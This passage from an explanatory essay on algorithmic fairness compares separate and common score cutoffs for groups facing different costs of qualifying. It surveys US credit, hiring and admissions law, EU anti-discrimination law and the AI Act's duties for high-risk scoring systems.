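Costs also differ within groups. If a quarter of each group faced the other group's costs, cutoffs of 70 for A and 60 for B would wrongly reject 2.5% of A, all with high costs, and wrongly accept 2.5% of B, all with low costs. That is still half as many errors as with a common cutoff. But a poor member of A who loses her place to a rich member of B has a serious complaint, even if the rule is more accurate overall. If half of each group faced the other group's costs, separate cutoffs would be no more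 accurate than a common one.

People may also misreport their group. A member of A gains up to 0.50 by being judged as a member of B, because she needs ten fewer points at 0.05 each. If a false claim costs nothing, all of A's members will make one, and the institution will in effect have a common cutoff of 60. If a false claim costs more than 0.50, for example because the institution checks documents and penalizes fraud, nobody will make one.

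An institution could respond to all three objections by basing cutoffs on something closer to the cost itself, such as income or where applicants live. If income identified costs perfectly, cutoffs of 70 for better-off applicants and 60 for poorer ones would classify everyone correctly in both groups. If a person's address identified their costs correctly three times out of four, the institution would misclassify 2.5% of applicants, the same share as in the mixed-groups case. An institution can check income against tax records. An address is also easy to verify, but an applicant might use a relative's.

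Estimates of cost don't have to be perfect either. An institution could measure costs in a small sample, as Björkegren and colleagues did in Kenya, and measure them again when prices change. A cautious institution could also move the two cutoffs only part of the way apart. Meursault and colleagues tested this by lowering the cutoff in poorer neighborhoods by a third or two thirds of the full amount, and found that it produced smaller gains in access and a smaller loss of profit than the full change did.

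### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law has two main doctrines. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) explains how both apply to lending.

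A cutoff of 70 for one race and 60 for another is disparate treatment. Lenders generally can't defend it as a way to offset unequal costs. Meursault and colleagues note that fair lending law generally forbids favoring any class of borrowers, even one that lenders discriminated against in the past.

A common cutoff instead raises the question of disparate impact. Under the traditional test, the claimant must first show that a specific practice causes the disparity. The institution can then defend the practice as a business necessity. If it succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the institution refused a less discriminatory alternative.

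At the first step, the result can depend on which rates a court compares. Under a common rule of thumb in employment cases, a problem is likely if one group's acceptance rate is less than 80% of the other's. With a cutoff of 65, the numerical example passes, because the institution accepts 45% of B and 55% of A, a ratio of 82%. But everyone it wrongly rejects is in B. Kumar and colleagues explain that in credit cases, higher courts generally expect the comparison to be between qualified applicants. This is much closer to comparing true positive rates and would reveal the gap between the groups.

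In the example, if an institution uses a cutoff of 70, a claimant at the last step could propose 60, which is equally accurate when the groups are the same size and accepts every qualified member of B. An institution that loses more from a false acceptance than from a false rejection could reply that 60 would not serve it equally well.

### Credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress broadened in 1976, forbids discrimination in lending on grounds that include race, sex, age and income from public assistance. For decades, its implementing rule, Regulation B, allowed disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a new version of Regulation B that November, received about 64,500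 comments and adopted its proposal unchanged.

The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. Under it, the act does not allow claims based on effects alone (disparate-impact claims). The CFPB argues that the act contains no language about effects, unlike other statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed such claims. The counterargument, which the CFPB acknowledges, is that House and Senate reports from the 1970s support these claims. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for this act, but Kumar and colleagues report that lower federal courts had consistently accepted such claims since the 1980s.

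A neutral criterion can still be unlawful if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy for a protected characteristic, intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A lender that lowers its cutoff in poor neighborhoods because scores are less reliable there appears to have a defense, but it has none if it chose those neighborhoods in order to approve more Black borrowers. Cutoffs based on income are legally safer because income is not a protected characteristic, although a lender can't penalize applicants because their income comes from public assistance.

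The rule also restricts *special-purpose credit programs*, which the act exempts from its ban on discrimination. Under the old version, a for-profit lender could reserve such a program for members of a protected group who would otherwise probably be refused credit or get it on worse terms. Meursault and colleagues thought these programs might be a legal starting point for separate cutoffs.

For-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They can still use other protected characteristics, such as age or religion, but only with evidence that each borrower would have been refused credit because of that characteristic. These bans do not cover nonprofit programs or programs that federal or state law authorizes. For-profit lenders may still design products for people with little credit history, which would include many of those who have to pay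 to build a score.

The CFPB has since withdrawn the 2020 guidance that told lenders how to set up such programs, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) believes the rule practically eliminates for-profit programs, but it represents the plaintiffs in one of two lawsuits against the rule.

Consumer Finance Monitor reports that fair housing groups and two analytics firms filed the first lawsuit in Washington, D.C., on May 27, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in its guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*,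 that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims.

### Hiring and admissions in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore can't set a cutoff of 70 for one race and 60 for another, however good its evidence that the two groups face different costs.

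The 1991 amendments also wrote disparate impact into the statute, so an agency can't abolish it, but the executive branch now reads it narrowly. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, limits liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It presumes that selection tools such as aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related. Under this reading, an employer would need only a rational business purpose for a cutoff of 70, and a claimant who proposed 60 would need evidence that it worked equally well.

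The Office of Legal Counsel also treats a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if it is meant to change the racial balance. On that view, even a remedy that ignores group membership, such as running every résumé through the employer's own AI tool, could be unlawful if the employer adopted it to hire more people of a particular race. An employer that adopted it to find qualified people it had been overlooking would be in a stronger position.

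The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. But federal guidance is changing too. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2026) voted in June to rescind its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines on hiring tests, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

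J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the June vote does not reverse two Supreme Court decisions that allowed some voluntary plans. In one of them, *Weber* (1979), the employer had reserved half of a training program's places for Black workers. That plan lowered the cost of becoming qualified without changing the standard for skilled work, so it resembles a subsidy more than a separate cutoff. Employers who rely on the decision today face agencies that are hostile to such plans.

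Universities can't set cutoffs by race either, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. In July 2026 the Education Department also stopped treating unintentional disparities as discrimination (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

### The European Union

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU law is more open than American law to *positive action*, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. The EU treaties allow but do not require member states to adopt such measures for the underrepresented sex at work. The directive on racial equality, which also covers services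 such as credit, has a similar provision.

The Court of Justice has limited preferences based on sex in employment cases. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted such a preference because the employer had to consider each candidate individually and could still choose the man. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a rule that preferred a less qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex.

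Separate cutoffs would be hard to defend under these decisions. Suppose a member of A misjudges the rule and stops at 65, and the institution rejects her but accepts a member of B with 60. The institution would have to prove that 60 in B and 70 in A represent the same qualification. That is true in the example, but proving it requires good evidence about costs. The institution would also have to allow individual assessment, which a fixed cutoff does not. Support with training is easier to justify. In *Badeck* (2000) the Court accepted a rule that reserved at least half of certain training places for women.

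The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies as high-risk most systems that score individuals' creditworthiness or select job applicants. Providers of these systems must examine training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The act does not require equal true positive rates or authorize separate cutoffs. Under its original text, these duties apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027, at the latest. The postponement needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council.

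### Which remedies require group membership

Many remedies work without the institution knowing an applicant's group when it decides.

| Remedy | What the institution needs to know about the applicant |
|---|---|
| Lower common cutoff, lottery or noisy score | score |
| Dropping a costly feature | the remaining features |
| Second ticket | résumé |
| Free retakes for everyone | test results |
| One classifier trained under a fairness constraint | features; group membership only in the training data |
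| Subsidy for group B with a common cutoff | score; group membership only when paying the subsidy |
| Cutoffs by income or place | score, and income or address |
| Separate cutoffs, stakes or weights by group | score or features, and group membership |

A subsidy for a protected group can be disparate treatment even if the later decision ignores group membership. An institution can reduce that risk by basing the subsidy on income, as testing companies do with fee waivers.

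To check whether any of these remedies has narrowed the gap, the institution needs to know group membership for at least a sample of applicants. Regulation B generally forbids American lenders to ask about race or sex, except when they take mortgage applications or test their own compliance. Kumar and colleagues found that few lenders run such tests, perhaps because they fear the results would help people sue them. The CFPB has sometimes estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses instead. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions and only if other data would not be enough.
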